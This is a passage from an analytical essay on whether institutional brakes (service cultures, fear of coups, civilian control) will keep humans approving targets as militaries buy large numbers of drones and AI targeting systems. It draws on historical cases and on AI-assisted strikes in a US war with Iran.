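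The command's approved mission, to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons, leaves open who will choose targets and does not require the weapons to act without approval. Of the $53.6 billion in Oliverio's breakdown of the fiscal 2027 request for drones, $4.5 billion, or about 8 percent, is for "collaborative autonomy". But large numbers of drones create pressure to automate. If a unit launches 1,000 drones in an hour and each needs a pilot for 15 minutes, the unit needs 250 pilots. If software does the flying and a person spends one minute choosing each target, it needs about 17 people. Letting software choose the targets as well would save only those 17, so most of the savings in staff come from automating the flying, which still leaves people the decision that critics most want them to keep.

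These brakes have not stopped the purchase of drones, but so far they have limited the command's money and legal powers. Whether they would also limit delegation has not yet been tested, because nobody has asked the services or Congress to give up human approval in exchange for the command.

### Whether the brakes hold in war

War has weakened all three brakes. The US Army abandoned its commitment to horses within about two years of Germany's attack on Poland. Saddam relaxed his controls only when he was losing the war with Iran, and tightened them again after it ended. Gates got the drones he wanted despite the Air Force's habits. Ukraine, whose army had Soviet traditions, created its drone branch during a war.

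The American war with Iran is the most direct evidence on AI. Stanley (2026), a Pentagon official, told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven and a related data system had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He said the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". If the strikes took six weeks, American forces hit about 310 targets a day, or roughly one every five minutes. No service or committee stopped this. Commanders still gave final approval, as the formal rule required, but at that pace their approval could easily have become nominal.

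The war was also an easy test of the rule. Iran could not threaten the existence of the United States, and American forces were already finding targets faster than in any earlier war, so they had little to gain by removing the last officer from the process. Ukraine has much more to gain, yet its pilots still choose most targets, possibly because software does not yet choose them better. No country fighting for its survival has yet kept people in charge despite good evidence that machines would do the job better.

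On this record, service cultures, fear of coups and civilian control delay changes that clearly win battles and sometimes stop changes of doubtful value. Delay can still matter a great deal with AI, because a system that looks impressive one year may look reckless the next, as the cavalry's early tanks did. Fear of coups is likely to last longest. A new war can discredit a cavalry general or make a legislature act faster, but a ruler who wins it still has to worry about whoever controls his army, including anyone who can update its software.
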